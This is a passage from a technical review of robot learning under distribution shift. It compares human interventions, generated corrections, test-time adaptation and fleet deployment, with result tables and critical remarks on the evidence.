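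That policy learns by reinforcement learning to help complete the task. Early in training, it makes useful mistakes because its estimates of which actions help are poor, so it pushes the robot into states that need correcting. Li and colleagues expect these errors to resemble those of a policy later trained on the same data. As the estimates improve, the disturbances get smaller and can start to help the operator.

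Li and colleagues compared this method with ordinary demonstrations and with random noise on three tasks. The robot had to push a USB-C cable through a tight opening, balance two cubes on a third, and remove a key from a keyboard with a small tool. Three operators recorded five datasets per method for the cable and keyboard tasks and nine for the cubes. They trained separate policies on each dataset and tested each policy in 20 rollouts. The table gives average success rates with standard errors.

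| Task and training method | Ordinary demonstrations | Random noise | Learned disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, behaviour cloning | 37% ± 6 | 48% ± 9 | 66% ± 4 |
| Cable, offline reinforcement learning | 35% ± 7 | 56% ± 4 | 67% ± 6 |
| Cubes, behaviour cloning | 38% ± 4 | 40% ± 5 | 50% ± 3 |
| Cubes, offline reinforcement learning | 42% ± 6 | 42% ± 3 | 59% ± 2 |
| Keyboard, behaviour cloning | 63% ± 9 | 69% ± 6 | 72% ± 5 |
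| Keyboard, offline reinforcement learning | 81% ± 6 | 67% ± 9 | 84% ± 6 |

Offline reinforcement learning learns from recorded data and rewards, without further practice on the robot. Learned disturbances gave the highest average in every row. The improvement over ordinary demonstrations is clear for the cable and cubes, but the small gains on the keyboard could be due to chance. Random noise lowered the average for offline reinforcement learning on the keyboard from 81% to 67%, but this 14-point drop has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could also be due to chance.

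All three methods used the same amount of recorded robot time, about 7 minutes per dataset for the cable, 17 for the cubes and 5 for the keyboard. Learned disturbances therefore improved the data without more recorded steering, though operators may have found the work more tiring. With learned disturbances, operators completed fewer cable insertions in that time (189 attempts across the five datasets, compared with 260), so the better policies learned from fewer but longer attempts.

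The type of disturbance may not fully explain why the results differed from those with random noise. On the cable and cube tasks, the learned disturbances could be up to twice as large as the random noise. Both had the same size limit on the keyboard task, the only one where random noise appeared to do harm.

The timing of the corrections is a more direct explanation. On the cube task with learned disturbances, people made most of their corrections while the robot was placing and releasing the cubes, which is when nearly all failures occur. With random noise, they made many of them after the robot had let go and was moving away. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical case for random noise assumes smooth dynamics, and a cube that either balances or falls doesn't fit that assumption well.

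Results also varied greatly between datasets. With ordinary demonstrations and offline reinforcement learning, one cube dataset produced no successes in 20 rollouts and two others produced 12. This variation is a good reason to be cautious about Tang and Zhi's results, which report one policy per method and task.

Li and colleagues didn't compare their method with ordinary interventions, so we can't tell whether disturbing an operator throughout a demonstration works better than waiting for the policy to fail.

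### Making many corrections from a few

*IntervenGen* (Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) uses software to generate many corrections from a few human ones. It studies robots that have the wrong estimate of an object's position. For example, a robot whose estimate of a peg's position is off by 4 centimetres moves to the wrong place, hits something, and has to find the peg from there.

In IntervenGen, a person corrects the policy in ten rollouts. The software then creates a new scene with a new position error and runs the policy until contact reveals the mistake. It takes one of the recorded corrections, shifts and rotates it to match the object's true position, and replays it. If the robot completes the task, the software adds the correction to the training data. It repeats this until it has 1,000 corrections. Because the policy makes a new mistake in each scene, the data contain far more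 mistakes than the person saw. Unlike RESample, IntervenGen doesn't need the policy to recover by itself.

The most useful comparison is with MimicGen, an earlier system that multiplies full demonstrations in a similar way. Both systems started from ten human recordings made under position errors and produced 1,000 examples. The table gives success rates over 50 simulated trials.

| Data added to the original policy's training | Placing a nut on a peg | Assembling two pieces | Loading a coffee pod |
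|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 human corrections | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| 10 full demonstrations | 42% | 12% | 12% |
| 1,000 demonstrations from MimicGen | 64% | 16% | 18% |
| 1,000 corrections from IntervenGen | 98% | 70% | 80% |

MimicGen's demonstrations helped less because they contain no recoveries. The person recording them can see where the peg is and steers straight to it, and multiplying these recordings adds variety but no examples of correcting a miss. The policy, which receives the wrong position, therefore never learns what to do when it misses.

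The scores are probably somewhat too high, because Hoque and colleagues report the best of about 40 versions saved during each training run. They did this for every method, so it is unlikely to explain gaps of 34 to 62 points. The simulator also gave every policy the object's true position after contact. With only partial information, such as the point of contact, IntervenGen's success rate fell by 8 points on the peg task and 4 on the assembly task.

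A human correction is more useful than a generated one. On the assembly task, 100 human corrections gave a success rate of 46%, compared with 24% for 100 corrections generated from ten human ones. But the person needed 29.9 minutes to provide 100 corrections and 3.6 minutes to provide ten. With 1,000 generated corrections, the success rate was 70%, and with 5,000 it was 88%. A large number of generated corrections can therefore make up for their lower quality, as long as the recorded movement works in the new scene. Hoque and colleagues limit their method to rigid objects and slow movements, so it may not work for soft objects such as towels.

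In another task, a nut's handle could be on either of two sides, and the policy's observations before grasping were the same in both cases. Training on demonstrations of both versions gave success rates of 64% and 60%, because the policy had to guess the side. IntervenGen's policy reached 92% and 88% by trying one side and moving to the other if the gripper closed on nothing. As with Ana and Ben, the same observation required different actions, but here the robot could find out which action was right from a harmless failed attempt.

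Hoque and colleagues also trained policies in simulation to grasp a block and tested them on a real arm. IntervenGen's policy succeeded in nine of ten trials and MimicGen's in five. With so few trials, the size of the gap is uncertain, but IntervenGen also did better in simulation.

### Visual augmentation as a competitor

Among these papers, the comparison with MimicGen comes closest to testing augmentation against intervention. However, the person recorded both the demonstrations and the corrections under the same kind of position error as in the test, so the result shows which recordings better prepare the policy for a known problem, not which method works better on a novel shift. MimicGen also differs from visual augmentation because it varies positions and movements rather than appearance.

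None of these papers compares visual augmentation with human intervention on a held-out shift. Tang and Zhi use additional demonstrations as their control, and Luo and colleagues compare imitation with several forms of reinforcement learning. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares how efficiently its method, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI use human guidance on five real tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that earlier work on reinforcement learning with human intervention doesn't explicitly consider visual robustness.

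Most of the gains were also measured in the conditions in which people gave their corrections. A correction shows the robot how to recover a towel in one scene, so corrections, like augmentation, are limited by the conditions they cover. If a person had corrected Kim and colleagues' arm using only black objects, the new recordings would have had the same gap as the original ones.

Software could recolour recordings of corrections just as it recolours demonstrations, provided the colour doesn't affect the right action. This would combine the movement supplied by the person, which image editing can't create, with colours that the person never saw.

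## Adaptation with little or no human feedback

When a person corrects a robot in a new kitchen, they show it which actions are right, but the robot also collects images and movements from that kitchen. Either could explain why the policy improves. Separating the two requires a control that gathers data in the same place without human judgement. Luo and colleagues came close when they ran reinforcement learning without corrections, but their robots still received a reward for finishing the task. Test-time adaptation without labels or rewards is a stricter control.

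### Learning from the robot's own movements

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, introduced Policy Adaptation during Deployment (PAD) for policies trained by reinforcement learning. They split the policy's network into an encoder, which turns a camera image into features, and an action head, which turns those features into an action. They also added a predictor, which takes the features of two successive images and estimates the action the robot took between them. Its loss is

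L = ℓ( a_t , π_s( π_e(s_t), π_e(s_{t+1}) ) )

Here s_t and s_{t+1} are the two images, π_e is the encoder, π_s is the predictor, a_t is the action the robot took, and ℓ is the squared error if actions are continuous. The loss is self-supervised, meaning the labels come from the data, in this case from the robot's record of its own commands.

Before deployment, training combines this loss with the usual reinforcement-learning objective. After deployment there is no reward, so the software takes one gradient step on L after each new image. This step updates the encoder and the predictor but not the action head. If disco lights cause errors in how the encoder represents the gripper's position, the predicted actions stop matching the real ones, and the updates push the encoder towards features that track the arm again. The updates accumulate until the episode ends.

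The main comparison used nine simulated control tasks with randomly changed colours. Averaging the published returns over the tasks gives:

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 467 |
| With domain randomization | 464 |
| With the predictor in training, but no updates in use | 489 |
| PAD, discarding each update after one step | 497 |
| PAD | 532 |

The third and fifth rows show the same trained policy with and without updates, so the 43-point difference comes entirely from data gathered in the new setting. Most of that difference disappears when the software discards each update, which means the policy benefits from accumulating experience there.

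Domain randomization did surprisingly badly, given that its training colours came from a narrower version of the test distribution, but it still beat PAD on three of the nine tasks. With video backgrounds, which don't resemble random colours, PAD beat all the alternatives on seven of eight tasks.

Hansen and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real arm. Each success rate covers 25 runs.

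| Task and setting | Reinforcement learning alone | Domain randomization | Predictor, no updates | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, patterned cloth | 48% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Reaching, disco lights | 72% | 76% | 88% | 92% |
| Pushing a cube, ordinary table | 88% | 88% | 92% | 100% |
| Pushing a cube, patterned cloth | 60% | 64% | 64% | 88% |
| Pushing a cube, disco lights | 60% | 68% | 72% | 84% |

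PAD's largest gain over domain randomization was 24 points, on the cloth, which increases friction as well as changing the view. That gain was only six more successful runs, so the individual figures are uncertain. In a simulated version with several changes to the physics at once, PAD's success rate was 76%, compared with 48% without updates and 50% with domain randomization. PAD may do better under these changes because its loss compares commands with the movements that follow, so it also responds to changed physics.

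These results are now mainly of historical interest as a comparison with augmentation, because they predate stronger image edits, such as SVEA's, and large pretrained robot policies.

PAD also depends on a good choice of self-supervised task. In a maze game, updating with the action predictor made the agent worse in all four altered settings. With new lighting, for example, the average return fell from 239 to −460. Predicting how far the software had rotated an image worked much better, and updates raised the return under new lighting from −84 to 312. Hansen and colleagues suggest that action prediction suits motor control and rotation prediction suits tasks that require understanding a scene. PAD spares the designer from anticipating specific changes, but the designer still has to guess which task will produce useful features, and a falling loss on that task doesn't prove that the guess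 was right.

PAD can't tell Ana from Ben, either, because its updates carry no information about what the user wants.

### Newer robot methods bring back a success signal

Several recent methods let vision-language-action models keep learning during use, but they still need feedback. According to *Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026), TT-VLA and EVOLVE-VLA adapt using feedback from the environment. The paper's own method needs to know whether each attempt succeeded.

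The method starts with a policy that can propose different movements for the same scene. The software samples eight proposals, and a separate verifier network scores each by how close it is likely to be to the actions in successful recordings. The robot then executes the first part of a weighted average of the proposals. After ten attempts at a task, the software keeps only the successful ones and trains a small set of added parameters to reproduce the averaged plans. After this training, the policy can make a single proposal without the verifier.

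On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, this raised the success rate of a partly trained policy from 54.1% to 70.6%. Training on the policy's own successes without the verifier raised it to 63.7%, so practice and a success signal provided more than half of the gain. When Hiratsuka and colleagues kept the verifier but trained on every attempt, including failures, the success rate was 64.4%.

On 140 LIBERO-Plus tasks with changes such as new camera views, adaptation raised a better-trained policy's success rate from 20.7% to 24.5%, a gain of 3.9 points with a standard error of 1.4. Training on all attempts, successful or not, raised it by only 0.7 points, with a standard error of 1.1. Experience in the new setting therefore seems to have helped little without information about which attempts had succeeded.

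The robot failed all ten attempts on 66 of the 140 tasks, so the method had nothing to train on and left the policy unchanged. A person who takes control can complete such a task and provide the missing example. Using the verifier without adapting the policy also reached 24.7%, so the main benefit of adaptation here was to avoid generating and scoring eight proposals each time.

These tasks were all simulated, and the simulator reports success. In a kitchen, a person or a detector would have to do that, and Hiratsuka and colleagues warn that a detector's errors would directly enter the training data. The verifier also learned from recorded demonstrations, so the method used some human guidance before deployment.

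### Training on confident mistakes

A classifier takes no actions, so it can't use PAD's action predictor. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) describes two common substitutes. Pseudo-labelling treats the model's own predictions as correct labels and trains on them. Entropy minimisation makes the model's predictions more confident by lowering their entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Peng and colleagues used to decide when a robot should ask. Suppose a classifier gives a glass mug a 60% probability of being a vase and 40% of being a mug, which is an entropy of 0.67. Moving to 90% vase and 10% mug lowers the entropy to 0.33, so the loss improves even though the prediction is worse. Greater confidence can help the model adapt if most of its predictions are right, but if many are wrong, each update strengthens errors that the next update trains on.

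PAD's loss is harder to minimize in this way. An action predictor that becomes confident in the wrong action still has a high loss, because the robot recorded the action it took.

*Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak et al., 2025) tested several label-free methods on a stream of images whose type of corruption kept changing. On CIFAR-10-C, the entropy-based method TENT reached 74.3% accuracy on the first corruption, Gaussian noise, compared with 26.0% for the unadapted classifier. By the last corruption, JPEG compression, TENT had fallen to 29.6%, while the unadapted classifier reached 73.2%. TENT's early success suggests that its accuracy fell because errors accumulated over the stream, not because any single corruption was too severe. With 100 classes instead of ten, TENT ended at 2.4%.

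A simpler adjustment was much safer on this stream. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages and spreads measured on the training data. Recomputing these on each batch of 64 test images raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 78.4%, without training on any predictions. But this method needs batches with a mix of classes. When images of the same class tended to arrive together, as they would from a robot looking at the same mug for ten seconds, accuracy was only 26.6%, compared with 57.7% for the unadapted classifier.

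Unreliable pseudo-labels remain a problem for larger models. Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, find two causes: a shift can disrupt the match between a model's representations of images and words, and irrelevant visual detail can obscure useful detail. *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) also identifies misleading pseudo-labels as a weakness and tries to improve them using the relations among images and among labels.

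### Three right-or-wrong answers per batch

Lee and colleagues' own method, BiTTA, adds a little feedback. For each batch of 64 images, a labeller marks three of the classifier's predictions as right or wrong. To choose the three images, BiTTA runs the classifier four times with random parts of the network switched off, averages the probabilities, and picks the images with the lowest average probability for the predicted label.

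The software stores right and wrong predictions in two memories, C and I. Among the remaining images, it collects a set A where the ordinary prediction matches the top label from the averaged runs. It then minimises

L = α·mean_C[−log π(y* | x)] + α·mean_I[log π(y* | x)] + β·mean_A[−log π(y* | x)]

where y* is the predicted label, π is the averaged probability, and α and β set the balance between feedback and self-training. The three terms raise the probability of predictions marked right, lower it for those marked wrong, and reinforce those on which the runs agree. The software ignores images on which they disagree, because those predictions are sometimes right.

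The table gives average accuracy over the 15 corruptions. SAR and SoTTA are label-free methods designed to be more stable than TENT. SimATTA is an earlier method that requests the correct label.

| Method | Feedback per 64 images | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 57.2% | 33.2% | 21.2% |
| Recomputed averages | None | 78.4% | 53.7% | 36.3% |
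| TENT | None | 53.4% | 18.6% | 7.9% |
| SAR | None | 78.7% | 60.7% | 39.7% |
| SoTTA | None | 81.7% | 59.9% | 36.9% |
| SimATTA | 3 full labels | 83.1% | 55.9% | 33.3% |
| BiTTA | 3 right-or-wrong answers | 87.2% | 62.5% | 40.9% |

BiTTA beat the best label-free method by 1 to 6 points. It also beat SimATTA, which received more information, so how a method uses feedback matters. Adding right-or-wrong feedback to the label-free methods improved them by only about 1 point on average, and TENT still collapsed on CIFAR-100-C.

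Testing BiTTA's parts separately is the most direct way to tell whether the gain comes from labels or new data. On CIFAR-10-C, self-training without feedback reached 82.6% accuracy, feedback without self-training reached 58.9%, and the two together reached 87.2%. Self-training alone therefore produced about 85% of the total improvement over the unadapted classifier, without using any labels.

That share probably depends on the shift. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, BiTTA averaged 75.6% accuracy on the three kinds of artwork, compared with 64.0% for EATA, a label-free method. The gap was larger on digits with misleading colours, where the recomputed averages were 96.8% for BiTTA and 45.6% for EATA, which fell below the unadapted classifier's 50.5%. Without labels, a method can detect that the colours have changed but not that colour no longer predicts the label.

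In these tests, Lee and colleagues answered BiTTA's questions with the datasets' correct labels instead of asking people. They assumed that the answers were always right, except in one experiment with random errors. They use the term "human feedback" to motivate the method, but the results show the value of accurate labels, not how well people provide them. Real errors may be harder to handle than random ones, because people are likely to struggle with the same blurred images as the classifier.

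At three answers per batch, BiTTA needed about 7,000 answers for the 150,000 images in the CIFAR-10-C stream. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people took 1.6 seconds to judge whether two images belonged to the same class and 11.7 seconds to choose among 50 classes. At 1.6 seconds each, 7,000 answers would take about three hours.

A robot also receives feedback on an action too late to change that action. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Bang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) includes this realistic constraint in its test. The model must make each prediction before the label becomes available, so the label can improve only later predictions.

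### Replies in a conversation

Chatbots seem well placed to learn from people in use, since users already tell them when an answer is wrong. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs*, turn such replies into changes in a language model's parameters or internal signals. Their algorithm, ROSA, treats a reply as a reward r of +1 or −1. It aims for a new policy that earns more reward without moving far from the current one:

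π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here x is the conversation, y is a possible answer, and a smaller β allows a larger change. The software has a reward only for the answer it gave, so it treats all other rewards as zero. If a rejected answer had a probability of 40% and β is 1, the target probability is about 20%, and every other answer becomes about a third more likely. ROSA approximates this target with a single update to a small part of the model.

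Wei and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts per problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the language model Qwen3-8B solved 55.8% with ordinary conversation and 65.8% with ROSA. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B improved from 25.0% to 50.2%. The models without ROSA received the same messages about their mistakes, so the gain came from using the feedback to update the model.

In these main tests, a script rather than a real user sent a fixed message after each wrong answer. The reward came either from a program that compared the answer with the reference solution or from another language model that had seen the solution. In a side experiment, five human annotators rated 50 answers to check an automatic judge. Changing the script's wording made little difference, but all three versions clearly rejected the answer. A real user might write "close, but I meant the other one", which software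 would have to turn into a reward.

Repeated attempts also make the scores harder to interpret. On a multiple-choice question with four options, three reliable rejections identify the correct answer. ROSA makes a rejected answer less likely to recur, so some of its gain on such questions may come from elimination instead of better reasoning. The software also resets the model after every problem, so the tests don't measure whether a correction helps with the next problem. The tests use standard benchmarks rather than a deliberate distribution shift.

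Wei and colleagues prove that reliable rejections move the target policy closer to answers the user would accept. They also point out that a rejection doesn't change the relative probabilities of the remaining answers. If a short proof and a long one are both correct, rejecting a wrong proof gives no information about which of the two the user prefers.

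## Reports from deployed robots and vehicles

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the shift and tested each policy in a few dozen rollouts. Deployed robots also encounter shifts that nobody designed. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes robots assembling boxes in a factory, where the flattened cardboard sheets stick together and bend. Long use also reveals rare failures. If a robot fails on average once in 200 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 12% in 25 rollouts and 78% in 300. Field use also shows how much human labor guidance requires, because someone has to staff the robot the whole time.

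Field reports are weaker evidence about causes because they rarely include a comparable robot without the remedy, and the organisation that built the robot usually evaluates it too. Reports also vary in what they disclose. *Physical AI* recommends that evaluations report the success rate, completion time, precision, rate of recovery from failures, number of physical interactions, rate of human intervention and number of safety incidents. The rate of human intervention is one of the easiest of these to omit, but it matters most for comparing augmentation with human guidance.

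### Computed corrections in cars

Cars have the longest record, beginning with augmentation. Dean Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes ALVINN, a small network that learned to steer a converted van from less than five minutes of human driving. As in the kart game, ordinary driving included few examples of recovering from errors, so Pomerleau's software shifted and rotated each camera image to create 14 more, showing the road as seen from a van that was off-centre or pointing the wrong way. For each new image, the software computed the steering that would bring the van back on course.

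Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA used the same idea 25 years later in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the main one to record two real off-centre views at every moment of driving. Software generated further views, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground. It labelled each view with steering that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. In their simulator tests, the engineers counted each human intervention as six seconds, and at that rate 98% would mean one intervention every five minutes.

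Both systems reduced compounding error without anyone labelling the network's own mistakes, because a simple rule is enough to calculate the right steering for a car that is half a metre too far left. The rule does not cover situations such as a lorry blocking the lane. Augmentation was enough to keep a car in its lane most of the time, but neither project compared its computed corrections with human ones, so the results do not show that augmentation was better than human correction. Tasks such as folding a towel have no equivalent of the centre of the lane, and designers of robots for these tasks have relied much more on people.

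### One arm and a full-time supervisor

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that runs the intervention loop while a robot arm does its job, so that the person and the robot together complete every task. This was a laboratory study of how deployment might work. A real arm inserted gears and packed coffee pods, and a simulated one assembled nuts and hung up tools.

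Sirius sorts the recorded actions into four classes: the original demonstrations, human interventions, ordinary robot actions, and robot actions in the two seconds or so before an intervention. Training is behaviour cloning, with the actions in class c weighted by

w(c) = P_new(c) / P(c)

Here P(c) is the class's share of the recordings and P_new(c) is the share the designers want it to have. They set P_new to one half for interventions, so if interventions make up 10% of the recordings, each intervention action counts five times. They set it to zero for actions just before an intervention, because those probably made the person step in.

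Liu and colleagues report that after three rounds, their method, Sirius, improved success over earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. Each result on the real arm comes from 32 trials of one trained policy, so its standard error can reach 9 percentage points. The earlier methods also learned from recordings that included interventions, so the improvement reflects how Sirius uses interventions, not the value of having them.

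Liu and colleagues also tested the value of interventions by limiting how many recordings were kept in computer memory. They kept only 500 recordings for each of the two simulated tasks, out of more than 3,000 for one and more than 1,600 for the other. When they discarded the recordings with the fewest interventions first, the policies did at least as well as policies trained on everything. Discarding the recordings with the most interventions worked less well. Liu and colleagues point out that recordings with more interventions also cover more varied situations, which may partly explain the result.

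The share of actions that came from the operator fell over the rounds on all four tasks. However, each round lasted until the operator had supplied a fixed number of corrective actions, equal to a third of the number in the original demonstrations. If that fixed number is 1,000, a round lasts for 5,000 actions when the operator supplies 20% of them and 20,000 when the operator supplies 5%. The operator steers just as much in both rounds but has to pay attention for four times as long. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the operator must watch constantly and that the share of interventions is a crude measure of workload. They also had only one operator per task, whose skill and caution could have affected the results.

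*ARMADA* (2025) presents a system of the same name for supervising several robots at once, and reports an independent test of Sirius. Over three evaluation rounds, the rate of human intervention fell by 8.8 percentage points with Sirius and by 23.3 points with ARMADA. But ARMADA needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round, because it rewinds the robot after a failure, so its rate had further to fall. The comparison also isn't neutral, since the team that ran it developed ARMADA.

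### Espresso, laundry and cardboard boxes

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trains its robots on their own attempts and on human corrections. Its method, RECAP, starts from a large vision-language-action model and demonstrations of the task. The robot then practises, sometimes with an expert ready to take over, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.

A second network learns to estimate the value V(o), which is minus the number of steps still needed to succeed, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. The software uses it to score what the robot did over the next N steps:

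A = Σ r + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

The reward r is −1 for each ordinary step, and the score A is called the advantage. Suppose the network predicts 300 more steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 220. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, so the robot got 30 steps further than predicted. If the second prediction is 290 instead, the advantage is −40. The software marks roughly the best 40% of the robot's actions as positive and automatically does the same for human corrections. It trains the policy with this mark as an extra input. In use, the mark is always positive, so the policy imitates the better actions.

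The table gives the attempts collected for each task. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it rises if the robot fails less often or works faster.

| Task | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Share with corrections | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | 0% | Throughput up 50% |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | 39% | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
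| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | 51% | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | 38% | Throughput doubled |
| Folding one shirt, collar up | About 1,000 | 658 | 40% | 97% success |

The team used four robots for the T-shirts and shorts and three each for the boxes and the single shirt. The shares count attempts rather than time, so they don't show how much steering people did. An attempt with a five-second correction counts the same as one in which the expert did most of the work. Amin and colleagues also describe robots making espresso for 13 hours straight and folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Few laboratory tests last that long, but the paper presents these runs as demonstrations, without success rates.

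The T-shirt result shows that a robot can improve without corrections, as long as someone labels the outcomes. The policy was already close to its maximum success rate on that task, so most of the gain was in speed. Amin and colleagues report that experts struggled to offer useful corrections once the robot folded nearly as fast as they did. They see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find on its own. That is plausible for espresso, where half the attempts included a correction, but they didn't train an espresso policy without corrections for comparison.

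The box results also depend on the number of rounds completed. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so anyone evaluating the method after one round would have concluded that it did harm.

The paper contradicts itself about whether people helped in the single-shirt experiment. The researchers started each attempt with the shirt in a position that often made the earlier policy fail. The main text attributes the 97% success rate to learning "without any intervention data" and reports 600 attempts in each of two rounds. But the appendix lists about 1,000 attempts without help and 658 with corrections. It is therefore unclear whether people contributed to the result, which would otherwise be the paper's clearest case of a robot removing a fault by itself.

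The company collected the data and ran the tests, and human raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people also had to reset the scene between attempts.

### Sixteen robots sharing one policy

Robots in a fleet can share corrections, so correcting one robot can improve all of them. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 two-armed robots made by AGIBOT, the company where most of the team works. Four robots restocked grocery shelves, coolers and freezers. The other twelve made tea, fruit juice and cocktails or packed shoes, which took three to five minutes per attempt. People took over when they judged it necessary. In one eight-hour run, a finished attempt typically became available for training after 41 seconds, and a new policy reached the robots 38 seconds after its release.

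LWD relies less on the operator being right than Sirius or RECAP does. It stores corrections in the same form as the robot's own actions and evaluates both by whether the attempt succeeded. To do this, it estimates a range of possible outcomes for each situation instead of an average. Suppose that two of ten recorded actions in a situation have an estimated value of 0.9 and the other eight have 0.2. The average is 0.34, which doesn't show that a good option exists. LWD instead takes a high quantile of the ten values, here 0.9, and uses a lower quantile when the estimates are widely spread.

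The table compares LWD with three alternatives. The team calculated the shelf scores as success rates, which the table averages over four tasks.

| Training | Shelf tasks | Tea | Juice | Cocktail | Shoes | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
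| LWD before deployment | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| LWD after deployment | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The overall score rose from 0.76 to 0.95. Of this gain, 0.12 came before deployment, when LWD was trained on 316 hours of additional recordings, including 188 hours in which people deliberately explored failures. Deployment on the 16 robots for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours in total, raised the score by the other 0.07.

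Wang and colleagues call 0.95 a success rate, but that term is accurate only for the shelf tasks. On the longer tasks, trained evaluators gave each step 1 point for a clean success, half a point for a small flaw or a single retry, and nothing for a failure. If making tea has six steps and the robot completes the first five cleanly but fails the last, it scores 0.83 without completing the task.

The comparison between HG-DAgger and RECAP comes closest to testing whether human corrections help in the field. Both started from the policy trained on demonstrations. HG-DAgger added about 60 robot-hours that included human corrections. RECAP can also use corrections, but here it learned only from the robots' own attempts, about 120 robot-hours over two rounds. Both methods averaged 0.85 but did well on different tasks. HG-DAgger raised the score for packing shoes from 0.70 to 0.90, while RECAP did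 not improve it. RECAP raised the score for tea from 0.64 to 0.84, while HG-DAgger's fell to 0.60. Wang and colleagues suspect that people correct inconsistently and that their corrections cover too few situations. Since the table covers only one trained policy per method, a difference as small as HG-DAgger's 0.04 drop on tea could easily be due to chance.

How a method learns from the data also made a large difference. When the team had LWD estimate a single outcome instead of a range and kept everything else the same, its average score on the four long tasks after deployment was 0.78 instead of 0.91. That gap is wider than the one between HG-DAgger (0.73) and the original policy (0.68) on the same tasks.

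The paper doesn't report how much of the 60 robot-hours was human steering, so it's unclear how much of LWD's advantage came from the robots' practice and how much from the operators' help. A store owner also couldn't work out how many robots one operator can supervise.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) removes this uncertainty by adding no expert corrections during deployment. Its fleets have up to 96 robots, and each robot collects data for the same length of time, so larger fleets gather more data. The design therefore shows the effect of adding robots, but it can't separate the benefit of more varied experience from that of more experience.

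### A folding contest with outside judges

Independent scoring is rare in this field, but competitions provide it. In *Learning to Fold*, Larchenko (2026) describes his entry in the LeHome Challenge, a contest in folding clothes with two robot arms. He finished first of 62 teams in the simulation round, with a success rate of 79.63%. He came second in the real-world final, where a jury appointed by the organisers gave him 865 of 1,080 possible points and the winner 895. He had never had access to the robot used in the final, so his policy faced a real shift that he couldn't measure in advance.

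Larchenko calls the report an engineering case study. He changed many things at once under time pressure and ran few controlled comparisons, so the report doesn't show which changes were necessary.

Larchenko's simulation policy shows how small an unplanned shift can be. The policy normally shrank each camera image from 640×480 pixels to 224×224 in one step. When he shrank the images to 320×240 first, people could hardly see a difference, but the success rate in simulation dropped significantly. He had trained the policy with light changes to colour, blur and camera position, but it still depended on exactly how the software resized its images.

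He had a little over a week to move the policy to real robots. To prepare it for an unknown setup, he moved the cameras on his own robot, recalibrated the arms several times and changed the lighting. He also heavily augmented every training image with colour changes, blur, sensor noise, cropping and rotation, and sometimes removed a camera's image altogether. The report mentions unexpected robustness to changes in the setup, but he had no version without these measures for comparison.

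Neither measure could teach the robot to recover from a bad fold. The organisers supplied 500 real recordings, all of clean, successful folds. Larchenko recorded 321 more by steering the robot and another 471 in which he let the policy fold and took over when it began to fail. He describes his recordings as "the only source of recovery" in the real training data. As in Sirius, his corrections got the highest weight, and the weight of the robot's actions fell to zero in the five seconds before he took over. The image changes applied to all the recordings, so the policy trained on his corrections with many colours and camera angles that he had never recorded.

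Larchenko's corrections were less useful in the simulation round, because simulated arms were difficult to steer and, by the time his correction tool worked, the policy folded better than he could by remote control. He considers the same kind of tool, used on the real robot, one of the most useful parts of the project. But he had concentrated on the hardest starting positions, and those in the final were mostly easier. He suspects he would have scored higher if he had spent the time refining clean folds from easy starts.
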